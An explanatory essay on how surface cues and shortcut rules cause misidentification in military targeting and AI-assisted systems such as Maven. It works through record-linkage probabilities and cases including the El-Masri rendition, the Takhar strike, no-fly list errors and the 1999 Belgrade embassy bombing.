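# Surface-feature shortcuts in AI-assisted targeting and the lessons of past misidentification

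## How a target is identified and what a surface-feature shortcut is

Target identification is the part of military planning in which analysts and commanders decide what a person, building or vehicle is, and whether they may lawfully attack it. Much of the evidence reaches them as surface cues, such as a name in a register, an address, a label in a database or the colour of a car. A surface cue is easy to read and often accompanies a category such as "weapons store", but does not define it. Software now gathers and sorts much of this evidence, and mistakes in reading it have killed civilians both before and since the software arrived.

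In this invented case, a shared name is enough to cause a misidentification. An armed group buys rocket parts through a front company called Cedar Star. An informant reports that the parts are in "the Cedar Star warehouse". An analyst searches the region's commercial register, finds one warehouse of that name and nominates it as a target. The building belongs to an unrelated family firm that sells animal feed. The group's own warehouse has no sign and is not in any register. The informant told the truth, the register is accurate, and the search worked correctly.

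### From first report to strike approval

The main public US doctrine on what should happen next is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary" and that the military is considering for action. Other forces define targets differently. NATO's *AJP-3.9* includes any area, structure, object or person against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States has entered a formal reservation to that definition.

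The target characteristics listed in the US doctrine include physical ones (location, shape, colour, heat or radar signature), which the senses or a sensor can generally detect, and functional ones, meaning what the target does and how. The doctrine describes functional characteristics as "often difficult to discern" and requiring careful reasoning from known facts. Whether an attack on a building is lawful depends largely on the building's function, but sensors mostly capture its appearance.

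Identifying a target begins with collecting evidence, which may be intercepted communications, informants' reports, satellite and drone imagery or public sources. Intelligence analysts then decide what the evidence means. For the feed warehouse, the evidence is one sentence from an informant and one line in a register. The analyst has also judged that the two refer to the same place, a step that is easy to overlook. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or place is called record linkage. The case has already gone wrong by this point, before anyone has looked at the building.

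Staff next create the target record, a database entry that gives what a possible target is, where it is, and the evidence for both. They open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material, and file it under an identification number. Facts about facilities are kept in a national database maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which the US instructions of 2015 and 2016 call the Modernized Integrated Database. Each facility has a numerical category code for what it does. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with the right producer code can create, change or delete entries in the controlled part of the database. Other producers submit nominations or requests for a change. This guards against careless edits, but someone who spots a mistake may have to ask another office to correct it. Suppose the feed warehouse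 is now given the code for a munitions store. Colleagues can then read the code without reading the informant's sentence.

Vetting is an optional review by intelligence agencies of what the target really is. The commander starts it for targets that seem to run a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the volume, and their findings do not bind the commander. The feed warehouse might well not be vetted, since a single clean match on a distinctive name does not look like a risky identification. Validation is a separate, later step in which a board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A store of rocket parts would pass, but the board can judge whether this building is one only from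 what the folder contains.

Positive identification is the requirement that a force be reasonably certain that what it is about to attack is a lawful target. The formal definition in the doctrine, however, describes only a method, identification from observed characteristics such as visual appearance or electronic emissions, and sets no level of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that abstract discussions tend to treat certainty as a threshold, a question of being "certain enough". *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, examines the basis for that certainty, which is the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment.

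In the feed warehouse case, positive identification fails to catch the mistaken nomination. Each regional command sets its own procedures for positive identification, both while staff develop a target and when a force engages it. Shortly before the strike, a drone crew compares the building below with the one in the target folder. The roof and yard match, and lorries are unloading heavy sacks. The crew has correctly established that this is the building the analyst nominated, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the analyst was right to nominate it.

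The no-strike list is a list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the rules for it. The regional commander is responsible for the list, and staff can generate a first version by querying the database for a set of category codes: one for hospitals, one for mosques, one for primary and secondary schools. They then compare it with the target lists whenever either changes. One code, in the less sensitive of two classes of protected place, even covers animal feed storage, but the query finds a feed warehouse only if somebody has entered it under that code. A site may therefore have a protected use that the query misses because nobody has recorded it.

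The same instruction directs the Defense Intelligence Agency to look for wrong category codes, several names or numbers attached to one place, and numbers that do not match names. A protected building inside a military base must have its own entry, and staff must assume that its function is protected unless they have confirmed otherwise. The building's entry and the base's may still share an identification number and differ only in code, suffix and, in many cases, name. The instruction also calls for the imagery behind an estimate of civilian harm to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but a footnote says this implies no such refresh standard for the database, so a place's label can be much older than the imagery used with it.

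Approval is the last step. The army, air and naval components nominate targets for a given period, their staffs merge the nominations into one ranked list, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes it. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Planners at this stage work from summary files with four parts: the target data, the weapons needed, the estimated harm to civilians, and the chance that the weapon gets through. Only the target data covers what the building is, and it is a summary of the folder.

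All this describes deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance. When a target turns up unexpectedly, forces follow a compressed six-step process (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current 24-hour period. Positive identification takes place during the "fix" step. The general standards stay the same, but the doctrine allows the target to be less fully described before the attack. One aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may perform all six steps.

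### What the Maven Smart System does

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks targets while a person makes the formal decision. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used machine learning to sort through drone footage, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other feeds into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven replaces "eight or nine systems". According to Stanley, a commander can use it to identify a target on the screen, receive proposals for which unit should strike it and with what, and pass the order on.

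Maven's parts work differently and fail differently, so it is misleading to speak of "the AI" in it. Van Roo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* gives the most detailed public breakdown. Van Roo worked around Project Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs a defence AI company, so he has both knowledge of the subject and a stake in it. By his account, computer vision models, trained on at least four million labelled military objects, scan imagery for things that look like vehicles, launchers and so on. A data layer that Palantir calls an ontology joins these detections to intelligence reports and database entries, and analysts query it much like any database. Another component routes each target nomination through legal review and approval.

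Palantir's platform gained a language model only in 2024, when it added Anthropic's Claude, mainly so that analysts could ask questions in ordinary English and get summaries of written reports. Klare reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Maven has also incorporated Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

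In the feed warehouse example, the vision model can detect lorries and sacks but not who owns the building. The database query returns the munitions code stored in the entry. The language model then turns the entry into a readable paragraph, and Van Roo sees a new risk in this step. On a dashboard, it is obvious that a field is empty or that a date of 2013 is old, but a fluent summary can obscure both. He thinks somebody should test for this fault, but he does not claim that it has caused a particular strike.

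Much about the system's use remains unknown to the public, and accounts differ on whether the language model helps to choose targets at all. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance, but Van Roo thinks Claude almost certainly did no ranking. Woodcock and Dorsey repeat reports that Grok "generated" 2,000 of some 5,000 targets that US forces engaged within 96 hours. Without an official explanation, "generated" could mean anything from proposing a site to formatting entries that analysts had developed long before. It is also unclear how much a language model improves accuracy. Van Roo says his own figures are illustrative guesses, and he complains that the AI companies have published nothing on how their models perform in this work.

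The evidence for the gain in speed is stronger. According to public figures cited by Van Roo, a senior targeting officer handles eighty targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with thirty an hour without it.

### Surface cues and shortcuts

The analyst in the Cedar Star case followed a rule, probably without putting it into words, that a warehouse carrying the company's name belongs to the company. A shortcut is a decision rule like this one, which relies on a surface cue and fails when the cue does not match the category. The idea comes from machine learning research. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world.

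A simple demonstration of a surface-feature shortcut uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to sort them and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to sort the shapes by their position and had learned nothing useful about their appearance.

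Nothing in the training pictures marked this rule as wrong. The network could sort them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules succeed on the training pictures and on any test pictures drawn from the same source, so an ordinary test cannot show which one the network is using. Telling them apart requires test pictures in which the shapes have been moved or resized. Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to identify a shortcut as a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails when the conditions change. A rule based only on memorised training examples already fails on new examples of the same kind, while the intended rule, sorting by shape, still works under changed conditions.

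Less artificial cases follow the same pattern. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues report similar behaviour in language models, and doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, because those datasets contain the misleading regularities too.

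Shortcut learning occurs when a trained model acquires such a rule because the rule worked on its training data. Animals and people can learn such rules too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences of colour, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint. Similarly, an analyst may have matched company names to buildings fifty times without trouble, but those successes are good evidence only about towns where each name belongs to one firm, not about a town where two firms share a name.

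Surface cues still have some value. Grass is a decent sign of cows, and most buildings belong to the company named on the sign. But these shortcuts fail when conditions change, and such changes are fairly normal in a war zone. People flee and others move in, schools open in old barracks, and fighters have every reason to take down signs.

### How misidentifications arise

The feed warehouse is a false positive, a person or place wrongly classed as a target. The number of false positives a rule produces depends on both its quality and the base rate, the share of real targets in the population being searched. Where real targets are rare, even a rule that wrongly flags only a small share of harmless buildings will flag many of them, because there are so many, and they may outnumber the real targets on the list. A rule that seemed accurate on a handful of suspicious sites can therefore perform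 badly when software applies it to a whole country.

A false positive can come from a misleading cue, a false or old record, or a failure to check, and small changes to the invented case show the difference. In the original version the cue is at fault, because every source was accurate but the name pointed to the wrong building. If the armed group had instead owned the warehouse until selling it to the feed merchant four years ago, and nobody had updated the database, an analyst who reasoned correctly from that entry would still get the wrong answer. The US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 seems to have been an error of this kind.

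Or suppose that the folder holds a page with the owner's name and tax number, enough to show that the two firms are unrelated, and nobody opens it. This is a failure to check. It can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or from lack of time. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike built from technology that armies already use, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence that a man is a combatant, skips part of it and confirms the software's rating. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a US military targeting manual, which warns in bold type that lapses of diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions". A failure to check rarely explains a strike by itself, because there must first be an error to miss.

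The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, because a database label is itself a surface cue, and someone who trusts every label, however old, is following a shortcut. Asking what would have prevented the error still helps to tell the cases apart. Correcting the entry would have protected the warehouse that changed hands, but not the one that merely shares a name, because its entry was already right. A counterfactual test would expose that fault by changing the name, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the building drops off the list.

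Such tests are easier to run on an invented case than on a real strike, because outsiders seldom have the strike's record, the query or the log of who looked at what. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that as people and software become more entangled, it gets harder to trace which information was available and which was ignored. For some strikes the cause is not known, even where the victims were certainly civilians.

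## Matching people by name

The Cedar Star analyst wrongly assumed that one name meant one company. The same mistake is more likely with lists of people, because people share names far more often than companies do, and one person may appear under several names.

### Why a name identifies poorly

Most societies use a fairly small set of given names, so a full name that sounds specific to an outsider may belong to thousands of people. In 2010, US forces hunted a Taliban official named Muhammad Amin, a name made up of two common given names and no surname.

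The parts of a name also mean different things in different places. A traditional Arabic name gives the person's own name, then the father's and the grandfather's, and may end in a word for a tribe, a trade or a place of origin. An official form with one box for a first name and one for a surname makes a clerk choose among these, and two clerks can choose differently. The same man may then have his father's name as a surname in one register and his tribe's in another. Neighbours may also call a man by a title such as Haji, Mullah or Engineer for decades, and a database with no field for titles will probably record it as a given name. *Zabet*, which appears in one of the cases below, is a Dari word for a military officer.

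Fighters often take war names, many of them descriptive. *Al-Masri*, for example, means "the Egyptian", but it is also an ordinary family name, and people who inherit it may have no remembered connection with Egypt. Matching a nickname as well does not always identify the right person. Reporters have described Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, flagging men who shared both a name and a nickname with a fighter.

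Spelling also complicates matching. Arabic and Persian writing normally omits short vowels, and some consonants have no Latin counterpart, so whoever writes a name in Latin letters chooses the spelling by ear. The European Court of Human Rights called the applicant Khaled El-Masri in *El-Masri v. The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012). The CIA Inspector General called the same man Khalid al-Masri in *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007), and the full name he gave his interrogators in February 2004 was Khalid 'Abd al-Razzaq al-Masri.

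### Exact and fuzzy matching

Exact matching accepts two names only if every character agrees, usually after software has removed differences in capitals, hyphens and accents. It would correctly treat Khaled El-Masri and Khalid al-Masri as two men, but it would also separate them if the two spellings were transliterations of one man's name. It would mistakenly treat every Khaled El-Masri in Germany as the same man.

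Fuzzy matching accepts names that are similar but not identical. One common measure, edit distance, counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. One change turns *Khaled* into *Khalid*, another spelling of the same name, but one change also turns *Amin* into *Amir*, a different name. Phonetic codes group names that sound alike. Soundex, an American code from the early twentieth century, keeps the first letter of a name and turns the consonants after it into numbers. Khaled and Khalid both become K430, but so does the English surname Kellett. Some newer systems use a language model to compare names instead.

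A looser rule finds more of the true matches but also produces more false ones. Even a good rule determines only whether two names agree. The chance that two records with the same name describe the same person depends on how many other people have names that would also match.

### How much a matching name proves

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, gave what became the standard treatment of this question in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It falls short of 1 because people misspell names and mistype dates. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people. Each agreeing field multiplies the odds of a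 true match by *m/u*:

new odds = old odds × *m/u*

A field that disagrees multiplies the odds of a match by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is normally well below 1. The probability of a match is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose an agency is looking for one man in a register of about a million people. Before anyone compares names, the odds that a given entry is his are 1 to 1,000,000. His name is common enough that one stranger in 10,000 shares it, and the probability that his own entry matches it, *m*, is 0.9. A matching name therefore multiplies the odds by 9,000, but the probability of a true match is still only 0.9%.

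| What agrees | Multiply the odds by | Resulting odds | Probability of a true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name (*m* 0.9, *u* 1/10,000) | 9,000 | 0.009 | about 0.9% |
| Very rare name (*m* 0.9, *u* 1/1,000,000) | 900,000 | 0.9 | about 47% |
| Common name and birth date (date: *m* 0.95, *u* 1/20,000) | 9,000 × 19,000 | 171 | about 99.4% |

Counting people gives the same result. In a register of a million, about a hundred other people have the common name, so someone matched on the name alone is one of roughly a hundred candidates. Even the very rare name has on average one other bearer, which makes a match close to a coin toss. Only one stranger in 20,000 shares the birth date, so requiring it to match as well reduces the hundred namesakes to an expected 0.005. If the birth date disagrees, the odds that the match is correct fall by a factor of about twenty, to roughly 1 in 2,200. A system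 that compares only names cannot use a mismatched birth date to clear anyone.

Fellegi and Sunter then derive two cut-offs from the error rates that the user is prepared to accept. Pairs that score above the upper cut-off count as links, pairs below the lower one count as non-links, and a clerk reviews those in between. The method therefore doesn't determine how sure an agency ought to be before it detains or kills somebody.

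Multiplying the factors is valid only if the fields are independent. In particular, strangers who share a name must be no more likely than other strangers to share a birth date, but in practice they often are. Suppose the common name is typical of a region where many people do not know their exact birthday, and officials there write down 1 January. If one in a hundred of the strangers who share the name also shares the recorded date, the date multiplies the odds by 95 instead of 19,000, and the probability drops from 99.4% to 46%. In the extreme case, the second field merely copies the first, as when one agency takes a name from another and both report it. The second report then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 0.9% even though the file looks twice as well supported.

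The starting odds need the same care, because they assume that the wanted man is in the register. If the chance of that is only one in a hundred, the odds start at about 1 to 100 million, and a match on both name and birth date gives a probability of 63%.

### The detention of Khaled El-Masri

El-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent, was born in Kuwait in 1963. At the end of 2003 he took a bus from Ulm to Skopje for what he called a short vacation, and on 31 December Macedonian police held him at the border. The European Court of Human Rights judgment gives several accounts of why. According to the head of Macedonian intelligence at the time, border officials suspected a forged passport, partly because the holder had been born in Kuwait but claimed German citizenship. A search of Interpol's database found no warrant. The police recorded no reason for holding him, only an incomplete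 handwritten reference to "tel. no. 9106 of 8 December 2003". That date is more than three weeks before he reached the border, so a notice about him, or about someone with his name, may already have been circulating.

In a sworn statement in 2010, Macedonia's former interior minister said that the Macedonian security service had told its American partners about El-Masri, and that they had replied that he was suspected of involvement in Islamic terrorism and sent a warrant in his name. Macedonian agents kept him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days, and on 23 January 2004 they handed him to a CIA team, which flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. The Macedonian government denied all of this. *El Masri vs former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*, the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the judgment, records that the Court held Macedonia responsible for his ill-treatment in the hotel and for failing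 to protect him from the CIA team at the airport.

The best evidence of what the Americans were thinking is the CIA Inspector General's report, which the agency released in redacted form in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union sued. When the Macedonians first held El-Masri, officers at ALEC Station, the CIA unit that hunted Osama bin Laden, believed he was someone who used the alias Khalid al-Masri. The released version does not name that person. The officers also had information supposedly connecting El-Masri to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan, but the Inspector General judged the connection "tenuous, indirect and circumstantial".

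ALEC Station knew it had not established who he was. A cable from January 2004 set out what to do if he was the suspect and what to do if he was not. The unit decided against giving him to the US military, partly because the military would have no grounds to hold him until somebody confirmed his identity and might release him within hours. The cable approving his transfer to CIA custody gave his date and place of birth and promised further "efforts to verify his true identity", so the agency planned to finish the record linkage after acting on its result.

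The CIA could have quickly tested the theory that El-Masri was a terrorist using an alias by examining his passport, since a man who had invented the name Khalid al-Masri would be very unlikely to hold a genuine German passport in it. El-Masri told his interrogators that the passport was real and suggested that they ask the German government. CIA experts did not examine it until early March, after an officer found it in an unopened box on a colleague's desk. They found that it was genuine. By then officers at the prison had been questioning his detention for a month, while the two officers most involved in the case insisted that they knew he was "bad". Headquarters accepted in mid-March that it had no grounds to hold him, but did not send him home until late May.

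The Inspector General's report and the facts before the Court suggest that El-Masri's name was only one of several causes of his arrest and detention. A similar name seems to have led officials to mistake him, a traveller with a doubtful passport, for a particular wanted man. The Sudan connection made that theory look better supported than it was, and his detention then lasted so long mainly because officials failed to check it. The German broadcaster DW, however, reports that police arrested him only because he shared a name with an al-Qaeda suspect, and cites the US Senate as having confirmed this in 2014.

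### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010, coalition aircraft attacked one car in a six-car convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010) announced the same day that the NATO-led force had hit a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. Officers also believed he was the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" for the province, part of its parallel administration. Ten days later, a joint team from the force and two Afghan ministries named the target as Muhammad Amin in ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010). Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, who led the team, was "very confident" that Amin had been in the car and was dead. The team could not rule out civilian casualties, and Scollo wondered why an election official or candidate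 had been travelling with a known terrorist.

*The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, reports that no terrorist of that description was in the car. The Americans had confused Amin with another man, Zabet Amanullah, and killed Amanullah in an attack that left ten people dead. Amanullah was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) explains that he was on the road because he was working on his nephew's campaign for parliament.

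Clark interviewed survivors, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit behind the attack. *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, by emptywheel, quotes the unit's account from Clark's full report. In that account, information from a detainee in US custody led analysts to his relative Muhammad Amin, whom they identified as the shadow deputy governor. They monitored Amin's calls and mapped the people around him, one of whom had a number in Kabul. At some point the analysts came to believe that the SIM card for the Kabul number had passed to Amin and that he had begun to "self-identify" as Zabet Amanullah, and from then on they followed the phone.

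So this was not a simple name match. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) reproduces part of a reply by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, which quotes a senior special forces officer as saying, "we were not tracking the names". If Clark is right, the analysts linked a telephone to the wrong man and explained away the name, which was evidence against the match. With the figures from the invented example, a name that disagrees should cut the odds about tenfold, but calling the second name an alias cancels that reduction. This is sometimes right, since insurgents do use aliases. But the alias theory also implied that there was no separate Zabet Amanullah, and a few questions in Takhar would have tested that. The provincial governor told NPR that Amanullah was not an insurgent and had been a well-known fighter against the Soviet occupation. Emptywheel notes that the two men had spoken to each other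 by telephone, which is hard to explain if they were one person.

The US military stands by the strike. Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, a NATO spokesman, told NPR in 2011 that coalition forces had killed "Muhammad Amin, also known as Zabet Amanullah". Dorrian said that they had tracked him for nearly six months, that several intelligence sources had confirmed he was the right man, and that later intelligence had confirmed his death. Military officials described their proof as iron-clad but said they could not publish it without exposing sensitive methods.

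Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist then at Harvard, says he found Amin alive in Pakistan in early 2011 and interviewed him. Identity papers in such a common name would prove little on their own, but Semple found that the man also matched essentially all the personal details the Americans had. This evidence, together with the biography of a second man who had been living openly, makes Clark's account much more convincing than the rival account. Several secret sources could outweigh this evidence only if they were independent. If they all relied on the same mistaken attribution of the SIM card, they would amount to one source, and outsiders cannot check whether they did.

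Clark (2014) reports in *The Takhar Case* that a London judge refused to allow a judicial review of a British police agency's alleged role in drawing up the military's target list, so the legal challenge did not settle the question.

### Terrorist alerts on credit reports

Companies have made the same kind of error without war or secrecy. From 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit-reporting companies, sold lenders an extra check against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software added a "potential match" alert to a customer's credit report if their first and last names matched those of someone on the list. It compared nothing else, although credit files routinely hold birth dates and Social Security numbers.

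In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and refused to sell to him. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car instead.

TransUnion had already received a warning in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), in which a federal appeals court considered the case of Sandra Cortez. The same product had confused her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman on the Treasury list whose birth date was 27 years apart from hers. Low base rates made such errors nearly inevitable, because very few people on the list can have been applying for American car loans, while many of their namesakes were.

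Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others who had received alerts over about seven months, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true. The Supreme Court did not accept that this made the alert harmless, and compared sending a lender such a label to defamation. But it ruled five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could recover damages for the alerts. The majority reasoned that an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had done no concrete harm. The ruling concerned who could sue and did not approve name-only matching.

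### The no-fly list and Secure Flight

The US no-fly list names people the government bars from boarding an aircraft, and a companion list names those who must go through extra screening. For most of the 2000s, airlines checked passengers against these lists themselves, relying largely on the names in their reservations, which often lacked a birth date. Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing in August 2004 that airline staff had stopped him repeatedly because a name resembling his was on a list.

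Screening of this kind produces many false matches because it compares every traveller with every entry. If a list contains 1,000 common names, each shared by one stranger in 10,000, checking a million passengers against it will produce about 100,000 false matches, however few terrorists are flying. Real figures are harder to find. In *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office examined tens of thousands of possible matches that agencies had sent to the government's Terrorist Screening Center between December 2003 and January 2006. About half were misidentifications. Front-line staff cleared other cases without sending them to the centre, so the total number of misidentifications was probably higher.

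The Transportation Security Administration's Secure Flight programme took over the matching from the airlines in stages, finishing by late 2010. Under its 2008 rule, airlines must collect each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex, and the government compares all three with its lists. Travellers whom the system has repeatedly confused with someone else can apply for a redress number and give it when they book. In the worked example, adding a birth date raised the probability of a true match from 0.9% to 99.4%. Nearly all the people who share only a name with a suspect can now fly without being stopped.

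The gain from comparing birth dates depends on the quality of the listed date. If an entry has no birth date, there is no gain. If the date is an estimate, the software has to allow some leeway. Allowing one year either side accepts about 731 dates instead of one, which lowers the 99.4% in the example to about 19%. Conventional dates such as 1 January also weaken the comparison, and a suspect travelling on a good forgery will not match any entry.

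Better matching also does not help people who should never have been listed. In *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007), the Justice Department's Inspector General found that 45% of the watch-list records reviewed after travellers' complaints needed correction or removal. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was listed by mistake. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because she was on the no-fly list. Nine years later, a federal judge found that the FBI agent on her case had misread the nomination form. It asked him to tick the lists on which she should *not* appear, but he thought it asked for the lists on which she should, so he left the no-fly box empty. Better matching would not have prevented her arrest, because the entry was about her and her name, birth date and sex would all have matched.

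## Wrong and outdated records of places

A building is easier to identify than a person because its location is fixed and unique, but its database entry can have the wrong coordinates from the start or become outdated when the building's use changes. Wrong coordinates led US forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An outdated label seems to have led them to strike a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, in 2026. In both cases, someone in the US government already had information that could have exposed the error, but it never reached the records the target planners used.

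### How a label spreads

A label starts as one person's judgement on one date. For example, an analyst might see a building inside the wall of a naval base in a 2013 satellite picture and enter the code for a naval facility. Other offices then copy the code, often without the picture, into a target list, a map layer or a briefing. Each copy may get its own date, so an entry copied last week can look newer than the observation behind it. A periodic review can also add a new date without new evidence if the reviewer only checks the entry for inconsistencies before confirming it.

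A label spreads whenever someone uses it, but correcting it means changing every copy, and only certain accounts can change the controlled part of the US national database.

When several databases agree, the label looks well confirmed, but the value of the agreement depends on where each one got its information. The odds method for matching names also works here. Suppose a database gives the naval code to 95% of naval buildings and, by mistake, to 5% of the other buildings near a base. If the odds that a building is naval start out even, the code multiplies them by 19 and makes the probability 95%. A second database with the same error rates and its own sources multiplies them by 19 again. If the second database copies a share *c* of its entries from the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by only

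(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.95) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.05)

| Share copied from the first database | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Probability that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 99.7% |
| Half | 1.9 | 97.2% |
| Nine tenths | 1.1 | 95.4% |
| All | 1 | 95.0% |

A second database is a much weaker check if even half its entries are copied from the first. It would repeat a wrong label 52.5% of the time, compared with 5% if it were independent.

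Two databases can also contain the same error without either copying the other. If two analysts had separately recorded the building's use correctly in 2013, both records would have become wrong once the navy moved out. If a hypothetical 1% of sites changed use each year and nobody updated the records, about 96 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong after ten years. A database that was excellent when it was finished could therefore put dozens of errors into a long target list.

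Planners may also take a site's absence from the no-strike list as evidence that it is safe to strike, even when it is absent only because nobody recorded the school or embassy there.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The planners believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military.

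The US government explained the error in two detailed statements. Pickering's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* sets out the findings he presented to the Chinese government on 17 June as an under secretary of state. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) contains the testimony that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave to a House committee on 22 July.

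The CIA had begun to consider the directorate as a target in March. It had the correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the air force needed coordinates. An intelligence officer in Washington tried to find the address on three maps, two commercial ones from 1989 and 1996 and a US government one from 1997. None of them showed the directorate or the correct location of the embassy. The embassy had moved across the city in 1996, but the 1997 map still had it in Old Belgrade and showed an unidentified building at its new site.

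The officer therefore worked out the position from other addresses, using a land navigation technique that the US military teaches for locating distant or inaccessible points. According to Pickering, the starting points were the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti and clearly marked on the maps. The officer drew parallel lines from these addresses to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers would be the same at both ends of each line. This works only if parallel streets use the same numbering, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the numbering continues where a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade, and the officer arrived at a building on a small side street, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

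The officer took a shortcut, using a map and no software, by treating the house number as a surface cue to position. The rule would have given roughly the right answer in a city with regular numbering, but the officer did not know for certain how the numbers ran on this street. Tenet told the committee that the technique was suitable for finding a general location but should not be used for aerial targeting, because it gives only an approximate position.

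The planners then entered the coordinates into several databases to check for nearby embassies, hospitals, schools or places of worship. Every database that listed the embassy gave its old address, about four miles away. Pickering told the Chinese government that the target and "no-hit" databases "were not independently constructed", so the outdated address appeared in both. Satellite imagery did not help, because the building had no flag or seal visible from above.

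Correct information was easy to find elsewhere. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but the report was about something else, and nobody entered the address in a database. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, and that embassies received little attention because they were not targets. He added that maintaining databases was unrewarding and often the first thing managers cut when resources were tight.

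The review could not catch the error because staff at the US European Command checked the coordinates on the target sheet against the database, where an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the same coordinates. Both officials called this process circular. At the CIA, three meetings considered the target, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The package sent to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers there assumed it was accurate. The CIA did not normally prepare such packages by itself and had no written procedure for doing so. Pickering also blamed past success, saying that everyone trusted the system because so many earlier locations had been right.

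Tenet called the databases the "critical linchpin" and said that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. That is true of this strike, but it understates the importance of the faulty method. If the officer's lines had met at a block of flats, a perfect list of embassies would not have protected the building.

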